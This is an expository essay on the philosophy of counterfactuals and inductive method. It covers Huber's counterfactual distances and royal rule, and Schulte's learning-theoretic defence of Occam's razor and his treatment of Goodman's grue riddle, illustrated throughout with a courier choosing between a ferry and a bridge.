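Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave counterfactuals truth conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On their approach, "if the courier had taken the ferry, it would have arrived by noon" is true if the courier arrives by noon in the worlds most similar to ours in which it takes the ferry. This explains why adding a detail to the "if" clause can reverse the outcome. It can be true that the courier would have arrived on time if it had taken the ferry, but late if it had taken the ferry and the engine had failed. The engine works in the most similar worlds where the courier takes the ferry, so the second counterfactual concerns less similar worlds.

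But this doesn't help the courier find out which counterfactuals are true. Lewis thought we have to use the counterfactuals we already accept to work out which respects of similarity matter. Huber objects that if this were part of the theory itself, nobody could test a counterfactual by observation.

Huber (2014), in *New Foundations for Counterfactuals*, replaces similarity with a numerical "counterfactual distance", which he leaves undefined. Suppose the distances this morning are:

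| | Arrives by noon | Arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bridge | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the ferry | 1 | 3 |

The closest worlds in which the courier takes the ferry have distance 1, and it arrives by noon in all of them, so it would arrive by noon if it took the ferry. The closest worlds in which it takes the ferry and arrives late have distance 3, so the remoteness of lateness given the ferry is 3 − 1 = 2. These numbers work like the ranks that represent grades of disbelief, but they describe how remote a possibility is, not how firmly anyone disbelieves it.

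Suppose the courier takes the ferry and arrives late. The 2014 theory doesn't require the actual world to be among the closest worlds, so, surprisingly, it can still be true that the courier would arrive by noon if it took the ferry. This means we can't infer that the courier arrived by noon from the counterfactual and the fact that it took the ferry. Huber accepted this in 2014 and suggested that it helps to think of counterfactuals in terms of what is typical. The ferry typically gets the courier there by noon, even though it didn't today.

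Huber's 2023 draft replaces distance with normality, in a purely descriptive sense, and changes the truth condition. The courier must still arrive by noon in the most normal ferry worlds. But if the actual world is less normal than those, the courier must also arrive by noon in every ferry world at least as normal as the actual one. The actual world is as normal as itself, so if the courier took the ferry and was late, the counterfactual is now false. It can still be true that *normally*, if the courier takes the ferry, it arrives by noon, which is a weaker claim. This is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would insist that the ferry would get the courier there on time while watching it arrive late.

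### The royal rule

Huber connects distances to beliefs by a norm modelled on one for probabilities. In 1980 Lewis proposed the principal principle, which says how confident we should initially be about something if we know its objective chance. With Cr for the agent's confidence and ch for chance, it reads:

Cr(A | ch(A) = *x* and E) = *x*

If the courier knows only that the ferry has a 70% chance of being on time, it should be 70% confident that the ferry will be on time. E stands for further information that is *admissible*, which roughly means that it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. Last month's sailing records are admissible, but a message sent at noon that the ferry has just docked late is not, because it shows that the ferry was late whatever the chance was.

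The royal rule has the same form, with R for the agent's grade of disbelief and r for counterfactual distance:

R(A | r(A) = *n* and E) = *n*

If we suppose that A has distance *n* and add only admissible information, we should disbelieve A to degree *n*. Huber (2016), in *Why follow the royal rule?*, counts information as admissible if it is entirely about distances and doesn't contradict that supposition.

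Under the rule, if the courier supposes only that the distances in the table are correct, it should disbelieve to degree 1 that it will take the ferry, and to degree 3 that it will take the ferry and be late. Its disbelief in being late *given* that it takes the ferry should therefore be 3 − 1 = 2. Since that is above 0, it should believe that if it takes the ferry, it will arrive by noon. This conditional belief matches the counterfactual.

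Other facts can break this match. In an example from Huber, someone is certain that the composer Bizet was French and the composer Verdi was Italian. If we told her that Bizet would have been Italian had he and Verdi been compatriots, she shouldn't start to doubt that Bizet was French. The rule applies most clearly to an agent that has no opinions about matters of fact before it learns about the distances. Nobody is in that position, but Huber suggests that counterfactuals about the future come close. If all you know about your friends' possible visit is that they would bring their children if the weather were nice tomorrow, you should believe that they will bring them if it is nice.

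In these papers Huber is concerned with belief rather than choice, so applying the rule to the courier's decision extends his account. The courier doesn't yet know how the crossing will turn out, which seems to suit the rule, but it does have other relevant beliefs, such as how often it has arrived on time after washing its windscreen. If it relied on its present conditional beliefs, it would expect to arrive on time given that it washes the windscreen, even though washing wouldn't help. A planner therefore has to use its beliefs about the distances instead, and these must be distances that hold its causal past fixed. The royal rule specifies how beliefs should follow distances, but not which kind of distance to use when choosing.

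### From a norm of belief to a logic

Philosophers usually choose between theories of counterfactuals by asking which sentences sound right. Huber thinks this method fails, because people disagree about how the sentences sound or about what to conclude from it. He wants to derive the logic of counterfactuals from the royal rule instead. The derivation has four steps:

1. An agent's grades of disbelief ought to form a ranking function, by the consistency argument.
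2. Grades conditional on some supposition also form a ranking function.
3. Suppose an agent is given every distance that holds at a world. By the royal rule, its grade of disbelief in each proposition should equal that proposition's distance.
4. The distances at that world therefore form a ranking function too.

So at least one distance is always 0, a contradiction is infinitely distant, and "A or C" is as close as the closer of A and C. Huber doesn't have to assume any of this. Lewis had argued in the same way that chances obey the laws of probability because rational degrees of confidence do. With the 2014 truth condition, the result is the logic called V. The revised condition gives a slightly stronger logic, VW, in which we can infer C from A and "if A were the case, C would be the case".

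Neither system includes *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either C would be the case if A were, or C would not be the case if A were. Lewis rejected the principle because he thought it false that Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots, and also false that he wouldn't have been. Stalnaker replied that neither claim is true or false. He added that denying both sounds contradictory, and Lewis admitted that it does.

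On Huber's account, worlds in which both men are Italian can be exactly as distant as worlds in which both are French. The closest worlds in which they are compatriots then include some of each, so, as Lewis held, neither counterfactual is true. The courier may be in the same situation if the ferry is as apt to be late as to be on time. Then it is neither true that the courier would arrive by noon if it took the ferry nor true that it wouldn't, although it would certainly arrive either by noon or later.

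The derivation gives Lewis only limited support, because the royal rule allows ties between distances but doesn't require any. Stalnaker could accept the rule and add a separate assumption that ties never occur. Huber leaves this assumption out because the rule doesn't imply it, and he can fairly ask Stalnaker for a reason to add it. The derivation also assumes that counterfactuals are true or false at possible worlds.

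Planners may not have to take sides in this dispute. Huber notes that conditional excluded middle holds for causal counterfactuals in the usual causal models, which contain no loops and in which each thing's causes determine how it turns out. He suggests that people find the principle plausible because they have these counterfactuals in mind. If the courier's model of the crossing is like this, then either the courier would arrive by noon if it took the ferry, or it would not arrive by noon if it took the ferry.

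### Why obey the royal rule?

In 2014 Huber said that the royal rule should not rest on its intuitive appeal and promised to show what end it serves. His answer in *Why follow the royal rule?* starts from Robert Nozick's 1981 condition that someone knows a thing only if they would not believe it if it were false. A smoke alarm that sounds whether or not there is smoke fails a similar condition.

The simplest version of this goal is too easy to achieve. An agent with no opinions about distances would never disbelieve anything true, but if it also obeyed the royal rule, it would have no opinions about ordinary facts either. Huber therefore looks at beliefs *conditional on the truth about distances*. In his sense, an agent tracks A if, for any two cases in which A is true, it disbelieves A more firmly in the more remote one, given the truth about A's distance in each case. If the two cases are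 equally remote, it must disbelieve A equally firmly in both.

He proves that an agent tracks A in this sense if and only if it obeys the royal rule for A. Let A be "the ferry is late". If the courier obeys the rule, its conditional disbelief in A is 2 when lateness has distance 2 and 5 when lateness has distance 5. Its disbelief therefore puts the cases in the right order, so obeying the rule is sufficient for tracking A. Now suppose the courier breaks the rule and disbelieves A to degree 3 when lateness has distance 2. In another case, lateness also has distance 2 but the courier obeys the rule, so its disbelief is 2. The two cases are equally remote but the grades of disbelief differ, so the courier doesn't track A. Obeying the rule is therefore also necessary.

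The proof that the rule is necessary depends on comparing the courier with versions of itself that have different beliefs. A courier that always doubled the distances would still order the cases correctly if we compared it only with itself. This is less troubling if, as Huber thinks, the unit for measuring ranks is arbitrary and the royal rule applies only when distances and disbelief use the same unit. The doubling courier may just be using a smaller unit. The theorem also covers one proposition at a time, because the measure of how remote a case is changes with the proposition. So it doesn't establish that obeying the rule for every proposition amounts to tracking them all by a single standard.

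Huber illustrates the benefit of conditional beliefs with Ann, who would never take a taxi without tipping the driver. Claire and Earl both know this, but only Claire believes that Ann will tip *given* that she takes a taxi. When Ann says that she took one, Claire can conclude that she tipped. Earl can't, because he never formed the conditional belief. Similarly, a courier without the relevant conditional belief could know that it would arrive by noon if it took the ferry, then board the ferry and still not know when it would arrive.

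This justification seems circular. Huber uses the royal rule to show that distances behave like ranks, defines tracking in terms of distances that behave like ranks, and then defends the rule as a means to tracking. Huber replies that the argument doesn't assume the theory of distances, that only the statement of the goal does, and that nobody has to adopt that goal. This answers the charge of circularity but makes the justification less persuasive, because someone who doubts that distances behave like ranks has no reason to want to track the facts in a sense that presupposes that they do.

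### Testing what would have happened

The courier can't go back and take the ferry this morning, but it can look at other mornings. In 2003 the philosopher of science James Woodward proposed testing a causal counterfactual by carrying out what its "if" clause describes and checking what follows. If everyone in a sample takes a painkiller and feels better, that confirms that people would feel better if they took it. Huber points out that this test concerns a population, whereas the similarity theories concern a particular occasion. He wants to connect the two, so that the courier can use yesterday's crossings to learn about today's.

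He does this by counting how often each outcome *fails* to occur. The absolute failure of an outcome is the number of trials in which it didn't happen. Its relative failure is that number minus the smallest absolute failure of any outcome. Suppose the courier has taken the ferry ten times and arrived on time eight times:

| Outcome | Times observed | Absolute failure | Relative failure |
|---|---|---|---|
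| On time | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The most frequent outcome, or mode, always has relative failure 0. Huber proposes that modes confirm counterfactuals much as relative frequencies confirm claims about chance. If the ferry was on time for eight crossings out of ten, this suggests that its chance of being on time is about 80%, and also that it would normally be on time.

The data are useful only under two assumptions about the mornings. They must be *independent*, meaning that, given the route the courier took each day, being late on Monday makes no difference to how remote lateness is on Tuesday. They must also be *consistent*, so that if lateness by ferry is remote on one morning, it is remote on all of them. Consistency is weaker than the usual statistical assumption that the chance of lateness is the same every day, since the chance may vary as long as lateness stays remote.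 Real ferries can violate both assumptions. An engine that breaks down on Monday may still be broken on Tuesday, and a winter timetable may make lateness normal.

The courier also has to count only the mornings when it took the ferry, and how it chose those mornings matters. If it takes the ferry only in fine weather, its records won't show what would happen if it took it in today's rain. In Huber's example, he would make himself drink coffee on Monday and Wednesday and go without on Tuesday and Thursday. The courier could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to take the ferry.

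Huber then proves what he calls the Obvious Observation. If the two assumptions hold and an outcome has a distance above 0, then in every world at a finite distance that outcome occurs only finitely many times, however long the trials go on. So if it is true that the courier would arrive on time by ferry, some crossings can be late, but the late crossings must eventually stop. This is less strict than most similarity theories, which allow no exceptions to a true counterfactual. It is stricter than Hannes Leitgeb's view, on which a counterfactual is true if the chance of the outcome is 1. Leitgeb's view allows infinitely many exceptions as long as they become rare enough, so the ferry could be late on the tenth crossing, the hundredth, the thousandth and so on.

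The counterfactual is therefore false if the ferry is late on one crossing in five forever, even though being on time is always its most frequent outcome. After a hundred crossings, the relative failure of lateness would be 60, which looks like excellent evidence that lateness is remote. A high relative failure can mislead the courier no matter how many crossings it observes.

The royal rule provides another way to use the same data. Supposing that lateness has distance *k*, each late crossing is surprising to degree *k*, so it adds *k* to the courier's disbelief in that hypothesis. Suppose the courier considers only distances 0, 1 and 2, and initially disbelieves to degree 3 that lateness has distance 0. As before, we lower all the grades equally until the smallest is 0:

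| Late crossings so far | Disbelief that the distance is 0 | Disbelief that it is 1 | Disbelief that it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

After two late crossings, the courier still believes that it would arrive on time by ferry, but less firmly. After three it has no opinion, and after four it believes that it would not arrive on time. If the ferry is late one time in five, the fourth late crossing comes by about the twentieth trip, and the courier then has a true belief that the relative failures had obscured.

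Huber concludes that after some point, any counterfactual such an agent disbelieves will be false. He admits that an overly cautious agent may never come to disbelieve some false counterfactuals, and further principles would be needed to guarantee that it did.

Judging by the table, even the weaker guarantee appears to need a further assumption. Suppose that lateness really is remote, and that the ferry is late four times in its first month and never again. The courier now disbelieves a true counterfactual. It will do so forever, because none of the three hypotheses makes punctuality surprising, so punctual crossings add nothing to any of its grades. Using the relative failures, the courier would have reached the truth, since punctuality soon becomes the most frequent outcome, so the two methods fail in opposite cases and neither is safe alone.

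For a ferry that is sometimes late, the courier would do better to estimate a chance. The record of eight arrivals by noon in ten crossings directly supports the claim "It would have an 80% chance of arriving by noon." Counterfactuals without chances are better suited to cases with hardly any exceptions, such as "If the courier drove to the bridge in a gale, the barrier would be down."

### Are counterfactuals true or false?

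Dorothy Edgington and Wolfgang Spohn deny that counterfactuals are true or false in the way that ordinary statements are. On their view, someone who says that the courier would have been late by ferry expresses a conditional belief, or a degree of confidence, instead of describing a fact about a crossing that never happened. Spohn allows that a counterfactual can have a truth value, but only relative to a person's conditional beliefs and a way of dividing up the possibilities.

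This view explains why it is so hard to find the fact that would make a counterfactual true. Its defenders also argue that if conditionals were true or false, we should be able to put one inside another as freely as other statements, which is often hard to do. Huber offers his own theory as a counterexample, since each of its counterfactuals is true or false even though none can occur inside the "if" clause of another.

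He also thinks accepting the view means giving up too much. If counterfactuals aren't true or false, neither are theories that rely on them, including counterfactual theories of causation and causal decision theory. The view also seems to leave out a kind of disagreement. In an example from Huber, Beatrice claims that if Australia had had two capitals, it would have had two prime ministers, and Desiree claims that it wouldn't. On Spohn's view, they have different conditional beliefs, but there may be no claim that one accepts and the other rejects.

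Huber's own position weakens this objection. He calls it modal idealism, the view that distances belong to the language or system of ideas we use to describe reality, not to reality itself. Beatrice and Desiree disagree if they speak the same language, but they may be using different ones. In that case neither has to be wrong, though one language may be more useful than the other. An expressivist like Spohn could similarly say that some conditional beliefs are more useful than others.

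The dispute makes little difference while the courier is still choosing, since on either view it needs conditional beliefs that hold its causal past fixed. It matters more afterwards. Suppose the courier took the bridge and was late, and the nurse says that it would have been on time by ferry. Huber can say that she is right or wrong. Edgington can ask what chance the courier had, shortly before it chose, of being on time conditional on taking the ferry, and whether the nurse's confidence matches that chance.

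## Which ways of forming beliefs are the best means to the truth?

Both of the courier's ways of learning from its ferry records can leave it with a false belief, no matter how many crossings it observes. Schulte looks for methods without this flaw, then asks which of them reach the truth soonest and with the fewest changes of mind.

His starting point is the problem of induction, which Hume raised in 1739. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has nourished us so far, so we expect the next piece to nourish us too. Past loaves don't guarantee this, and Hume thought such expectations had no justification beyond custom. Philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap later tried to find an inductive logic whose rules would be correct in themselves. Hans Reichenbach instead defended induction as a means to an end. If the ferry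 has been on time for eight crossings out of ten, his "straight rule" is to conjecture that it will be on time for 80% of crossings in the long run, and to adjust the figure after further crossings. The proportion may never approach a limit, but if it does, the conjectures will approach the same limit, so someone who wants to find the limit can use the rule without first showing that there is one.

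Wesley Salmon objected that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A courier could conjecture 5% for the first million crossings, whatever it observed, then adopt the straight rule and still converge. Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach also needed pure norms of inductive rationality. Schulte answers that we can add more ends instead. An inquirer who wants to reach the truth quickly, and without changing their mind more than necessary, has much less freedom in the short run.

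### What makes a method reliable

Schulte considers questions with several possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The inquirer makes observations one after another without end, and a *data stream* is a complete sequence of them. Each hypothesis is correct on some data streams and incorrect on others. For example, "The ferry never fails" is correct only on the stream in which every sailing is on time. The inquirer's background knowledge rules out some streams. A set of hypotheses and some background knowledge together make up a *discovery problem*.

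A *method* is a rule that assigns a conjecture to every finite series of observations. It *converges* on a data stream if, from some point on, its conjectures are consistent and always imply the correct hypothesis. The *convergence time* is the number of observations this takes. A *reliable* method converges on every data stream that the background knowledge allows. A *retraction* is a switch from conjecturing one of the hypotheses to conjecturing another or suspending judgement. Moving from no opinion to a conjecture doesn't count.

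Schulte compares methods by two tests from decision theory. The first rules out any method that another *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every possible data stream and better on at least one. The second, *minimax*, favours the method whose worst possible result is best.

If all we want is to converge to the truth, the undominated methods are exactly the reliable ones. Suppose a method fails on some stream. We can change it to give the right answer for as long as the observations match that stream. Every other stream eventually departs from this one, and from then on the changed method makes the same conjectures as the original, so it still converges to the truth wherever the original did. Hilary Putnam made a similar criticism of Carnap's inductive logic in 1963, showing that other methods could detect regularities across a wider range of possibilities. His work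 and Mark Gold's founded formal learning theory, the mathematical field to which Schulte's work belongs.

A reliable method can drop a hypothesis before the evidence refutes it. On Huber's account, if the ferry would get the courier there on time, only finitely many crossings can be late. Suppose the courier knows that either only finitely many crossings will be late or only finitely many will be on time. No finite record refutes either hypothesis, because all the late crossings so far might be exceptions. A courier that waited for a refutation could be wrong forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives a reliable rule for an equivalent problem about white and black swans. The courier can start with either hypothesis and switch whenever more than 70% of the crossings so far support the other one. The exceptions will eventually run out, and the courier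 will then settle on the right answer. But a method is reliable only relative to background knowledge. If the ferry is late for one crossing in five forever, both hypotheses are false and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Reaching the truth quickly

Speed alone is a trivial goal, since someone who never changes their first conjecture converges immediately if that conjecture is right. Schulte therefore compares only reliable methods, and calls one *data-minimal* if no other reliable method dominates it in convergence time.

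He proves that a reliable method is data-minimal if and only if its user always takes the current conjecture seriously, meaning that at every stage there is some possible continuation of the data on which they would keep that conjecture forever. Someone who waits for more evidence before answering fails this condition, as does someone who has already decided to drop their conjecture next week whatever happens.

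To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the courier is waiting. Pick a possible continuation of the data on which it would settle on an answer at least as early as on any other. If the courier gave that answer now, and kept giving it while the data matched that continuation, it would converge sooner there. It would converge no later on the other continuations, because it wasn't going to settle earlier on any of them than on the one picked.

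The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that a courier always takes its conjectures seriously and that a rival converges sooner on some stream. The two must give different answers at some stage of that stream. From that stage, the courier keeps its answer forever on at least one continuation, and since its method is reliable, that answer is correct there. The rival's answer at that stage is therefore wrong on this continuation, so the rival converges later than the courier there and doesn't dominate it.

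This is a mild requirement. It excludes hesitation but leaves open which conjecture to make.

### Particles that may not exist

Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a certain particle exists. She will run better and better experiments, and Schulte assumes that any particle she detects exists and that she will eventually detect it if it exists. One method is to conjecture that there is no such particle until an experiment detects one. Another is to start by conjecturing that it exists and give up if the first ten experiments find nothing. Both methods are reliable and data-minimal. They require the following numbers of retractions:

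| | Never detected | Detected in the first ten experiments | Detected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "no such particle" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts with "it exists" | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Neither method dominates the other in retractions, but the worst case is one retraction for the first and two for the second. Giving up after a thousand experiments instead of ten wouldn't reduce the second method's worst case. A reliable physicist who starts with "it exists" has to give up eventually if nothing turns up, and the next experiment might then detect the particle. No reliable method can guarantee zero retractions, because if nothing turns up, the physicist eventually has to conjecture that there is no particle, and she may then find it.

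She could also limit herself to one retraction at worst by suspending judgement for a while before conjecturing that there is no particle, but then her method wouldn't be data-minimal. So starting with "no such particle" is the only method that is reliable, is data-minimal and minimizes retractions in the worst case. Schulte calls it the Occam rule, after Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more entities than necessary.

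This defence of the razor doesn't assume that the world is simple or that the particle probably doesn't exist. Kevin Kelly, who developed much of formal learning theory, compares following the razor to taking a straight highway instead of back roads. Both lead to the destination, but the back roads have more turns.

Someone might object that judging methods by their worst case is too pessimistic, since we may be willing to risk a bad result for the chance of a very good one. Schulte replies that we don't have to give up that chance here. Someone using a data-minimal method always has a conjecture that they might never need to retract, so they could converge without further retractions.

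The argument applies only to things we could observe, but the same ends can require physicists to posit particles they can't detect. Physicists use laws that conserve quantities such as charge to explain why certain reactions never occur. The method that minimises retractions is to choose laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. Sometimes no laws can do this unless the physicist also posits an undetected particle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the method, applied to the known data, gives laws that make the same predictions as the ones physicists use, and rediscovers the electron antineutrino.

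Schulte gives a reason for an inquirer to care about the number of retractions, citing Thomas Kuhn's point that scientists who abandon a theory have to retrain and re-equip. For a planner, a retraction can also undo arrangements that depended on the old belief.

### Green and grue

In Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and we examine it before the *t*-th emerald, or if it is blue and we examine it *t*-th or later, where *t* is some chosen number. Every emerald we have examined before the *t*-th is both green and grue. Why should we conclude that all emeralds are green rather than that all are grue?

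Schulte studies a version in which *t* can be any positive whole number. The hypotheses are that all the emeralds we examine are green, that they are all grue(1), all grue(2), and so on. The natural rule is to conjecture that all are green until a blue one appears. If the first blue emerald is the seventh, all emeralds must be grue(7), and we settle the question after one retraction.

Suppose someone has seen two green emeralds and conjectures that all emeralds are grue(5). If the next three are also green, this person has to retract the conjecture. If green emeralds keep coming, they must eventually conjecture that all emeralds are green, because otherwise they would never reach the truth if all emeralds were green. But the next emerald may then be blue, which forces a second retraction. The same can happen to anyone who conjectures a grue hypothesis after seeing only green emeralds. The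 natural rule is therefore the only reliable and data-minimal method that minimaxes retractions, a result Schulte obtained with Kelly.

Goodman also argued that no such solution is possible. He defined "bleen" by reversing the colours in "grue". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen from then on". Norton (2003) explains in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the two pairs of definitions are perfectly symmetrical, which is supposed to show that any evidence for the ordinary pattern equally supports the other.

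Schulte's result depends only on which observations would verify or refute which hypotheses, and that stays the same whichever words we treat as basic. However many green emeralds we see, the next could be blue, so we can never verify that all are green. But if all are grue(7), seeing the seventh emerald will verify that they are by refuting every alternative. Speakers of the grue language would find the same difference and arrive at the same best conjecture, though they would describe it in more complicated words.

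The asymmetry comes from the list of hypotheses. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte 2001) describes the list as a pragmatic factor, since it depends on which hypotheses the inquirer is willing to consider. With a shorter list, the natural rule can lose its advantage.

### When speed and steadiness conflict

In what Schulte calls the one-shot riddle, there are only two hypotheses. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(10). We could wait for the tenth emerald, conjecture green from the start, or conjecture grue from the start:

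| | If all are green | If all are grue(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Settles at the tenth emerald, no retractions | Settles at the tenth emerald, no retractions |
| Start with green | Settles at once, no retractions | Settles at the tenth emerald, one retraction |
| Start with grue(10) | Settles at the tenth emerald, one retraction | Settles at once, no retractions |

Waiting avoids all retractions, but both other methods dominate it in speed. Schulte thinks that inquirers have to weigh speed against retractions for themselves. Waiting makes sense if we will examine the tenth emerald tomorrow, but twenty years may be too long. The table also gives no reason to prefer green to grue. The two hypotheses are symmetrical here, since the tenth emerald will verify whichever is true.

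If the list includes grue(1) up to some last grue(*m*), two data-minimal rules never need more than one retraction. One is the natural rule, and the other starts with grue(*m*). Schulte avoids this tie by letting the list go on forever, on the grounds that when *m* arrives, we may well consider *m* + 1. For a planner, the tie may not matter much. Suppose a ferry will make exactly 10,000 crossings before the company scraps it. The courier could conjecture that the ferry will never fail or that it will first fail on its last crossing. Either way, the courier should expect each of the first 9,999 crossings to succeed.

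### How hard is the question?

Minimaxing allows a method some retractions. If we applied the dominance test to retractions instead, we would have to avoid them altogether. Schulte illustrates the problem with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that some computer program can match human intelligence. He imagines researchers who have tried many programs without success. If they try one more before giving up the hypothesis, they may avoid a retraction, and they lose nothing in the long run. But the same is true after every further failure, so if they always reason this way, they will never give up the hypothesis, even if it is false.

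A reliable inquirer can be sure of avoiding all retractions only if the evidence is certain to settle the question eventually. If they conjecture a hypothesis that could still be false given the evidence so far, they may have to retract it, because a reliable inquirer must eventually abandon a false hypothesis. So they can be sure of never retracting only if they wait for proof, and waiting is reliable only if proof will always come. The same condition applies to an inquirer who wants a limit on how many false conjectures they will make.

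Schulte uses such results to rank standards by how strict they are. Each standard in the table can be met for fewer questions than any standard below it. The examples adapt his results to the courier.

| What a reliable method can achieve | When it is possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The truth by a fixed deadline | The evidence will settle the question by a known time | Are all emeralds green or all grue(10)? |
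| No retractions | The evidence will settle it eventually | Will the ferry's first breakdown, which is certain to come, be in the engine or the steering? |
| At most one retraction | The evidence may never settle it | Will the ferry ever break down? |
| At most two retractions | The same | Does the island have no toll roads, one, or more? |
| Convergence that no reliable method dominates in speed | Any question that has a reliable method | Are only finitely many crossings late, or only finitely many on time? |

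Questions that need at most three retractions, at most four, and so on fall between the last two rows. The question in the last row has no such limit, because a long run of late crossings can lead any reliable courier to one answer, a long run of punctual ones can lead the courier back, and this can happen any number of times.

The number of retractions we may need to answer a question is also connected to simplicity. In the toll example, finding two toll roads would verify "more than one", so that hypothesis has rank 0. Once it is removed, finding a single toll road would verify "exactly one", which has rank 1. That leaves "none", with rank 2. The highest rank is the number of retractions we may need, and the hypothesis with that rank counts as the simplest. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants to minimise retractions should conjecture only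 the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and suspend judgement if several are equally simple. This measure doesn't depend on language either, but it can give surprising results. For example, a physical theory with more independent conservation laws counts as simpler, because it rules out more reactions.

Schulte leaves expected utility out of this ranking partly because a single utility function would hide the conflicts between speed and steadiness that he wants to study. Subjective probabilities would also make the best method depend on the inquirer's opinions, whereas he wants it to depend only on the question. Finally, probability can hide how hard a question is, because for any discovery problem and any ordinary probability distribution, some method converges to the truth with probability 1, even if no method does so on every possible stream of data.

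But an inquirer who does have good probabilities would be unwise to ignore them. Suppose the physicist has a 90% chance of detecting the particle in the first ten experiments, a 5% chance of detecting it later and a 5% chance of never detecting it. On average, she would make 0.95 retractions if she started with "no such particle" and only 0.15 if she started with "it exists". The Occam rule has the better worst case, but in this situation it would usually lead her to make a retraction she could have avoided.

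### Chart's riddle

In 2000 David Chart published a riddle in which, after a sample of green emeralds, Schulte's criteria favour the conjecture that all emeralds are grue. We can build a similar one by supposing that the first nine emeralds are certain to be green and that the later ones will be blue until some point, if any, at which they become green and stay green. The change could come at the tenth emerald, in which case all of them are green, or at any later one. Someone who conjectures that all are grue(10) will need at most one retraction. Someone who starts with "all are green" may have to retract when the tenth emerald is blue and again when green ones return.

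In a reply, *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* (2000), Schulte accepted that Chart's construction was correct but disputed its philosophical moral. He took the example to show that his method has no built-in bias towards green. This is a good defence of the theory, but it implies that the theory only partly answers Goodman. We can use the theory to derive the natural conclusion once we have the natural list of possibilities, but not to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

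The solution to the riddle also depends on counting every kind of retraction. Konstantin Genin and Kelly argue that the worst kind is giving up a true hypothesis for a false one. If all emeralds are green, someone who moves from grue(5) to grue(8) only replaces one falsehood with another. So if we count only the worst kind, someone can conjecture one grue hypothesis after another without a penalty, provided that they eventually reach "all are green" and keep it until a blue emerald appears. The Occam rule still holds under this count, because a physicist who starts by conjecturing that a particle exists and then drops the conjecture may be abandoning the truth, whereas one who starts with "no such particle" retracts only when she has proof that she was wrong.

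### Does it answer Hume?

Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that formal learning theory can answer Hume if we treat the principle of induction as a norm rather than as a claim about the world. Someone who wants to know whether all emeralds are green, and who keeps finding green ones, has to conclude at some point that they all are. Otherwise they will never reach the right answer if all emeralds are green. We can prove this by logic alone, without assuming that the future will resemble the past, so the argument isn't circular in the way Hume described.

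Colin Howson replied in 2011 that formal learning theory cannot in principle answer Hume's question. He argued that we can't justify inductive conclusions without supplying inductive assumptions of our own. Steel defended his own argument the same year.

Steel's argument gives us a reason to generalise sooner or later, but no reason to expect the *next* emerald to be green. The courier needs a reason of the second kind if it has to decide this morning whether to rely on the ferry. Schulte's other ends help it choose what to conjecture now, but only because the conjecture is part of an efficient policy. The courier still has no reason to think the conjecture is more likely to be true than false. If Hume was asking for such a reason, Howson is right that Hume hasn't received one. Steel can fairly reply that a justified policy is worth having anyway, since a sceptic who refuses to generalise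 is certain to miss the truth if all emeralds are green.

Learning theory also lets us test whether following other norms of belief ever prevents an inquirer from reaching the truth. The AGM theory of belief revision passes one such test, because any question that some method can answer reliably can also be answered reliably by a method that revises beliefs as AGM requires. But that result applies to ideal reasoners. In 1995 Kelly and Schulte showed that agents with limited powers of reasoning can't reliably assess certain hypotheses if they have to reject a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it. They may need to collect more data before they can detect the contradiction.

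### Simplicity when the data are noisy

Schulte's theorems depend on observations that can conclusively verify or refute a hypothesis, which is rarely possible for statistical hypotheses. A coin with a 90% chance of landing heads could still land tails a million times in a row. Learning theorists have therefore adapted his ends to probabilities. A statistical method is reliable if its chance of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the sample grows. The counterpart of a retraction is a drop in that chance. For example, a trial with 1,000 patients might have a 90% chance of correctly finding that a vaccine works, while a trial with 1,500 has only an 80% chance. Genin showed in 2018 that common statistical methods can have such drops, but that in many situations we can keep them as small as we like.

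*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives a means-ends argument for simplicity in machine learning. Suppose the courier wants to predict from the wind forecast whether the bridge will be closed. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so no rule will be right every day. The courier first chooses a class of rules, such as all those of the form "the bridge is closed if the forecast is above *w* miles an hour". It then picks the rule in the class that made the fewest mistakes on past days, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation.

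The courier wants a guarantee that the rule it picks will probably do nearly as well on future days as the best rule in the class. Whether such a guarantee is possible depends on the class's VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The courier's class has dimension 1, because its rules can label a single forecast either "open" or "closed", but none of them predicts that the bridge will close on the calmer of two days and stay open on the windier one. If the rules could also include an upper limit, above which the bridge was open again, the dimension would be 2.

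A class offers this guarantee if and only if its VC dimension *d* is finite, which is the central theorem of the field. The courier needs a number of days roughly proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best rule's error rate. Halving ε quadruples this number. With δ at 5%, raising *d* from 1 to 20 increases it almost sixfold. Sterkenburg concludes that if we want strong guarantees, we should express what we already know as the simplest class of rules we can, meaning one with a low VC dimension.

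Simplicity here is a property of the whole class of rules rather than of any single rule in it, and the courier has to choose the class before it looks at the data. The measure can also conflict with ordinary ideas of simplicity. A single number specifies a sine curve of the form sin(α*x*), but the class of all such curves has infinite VC dimension, because some curve in it can fit almost any pattern of data.

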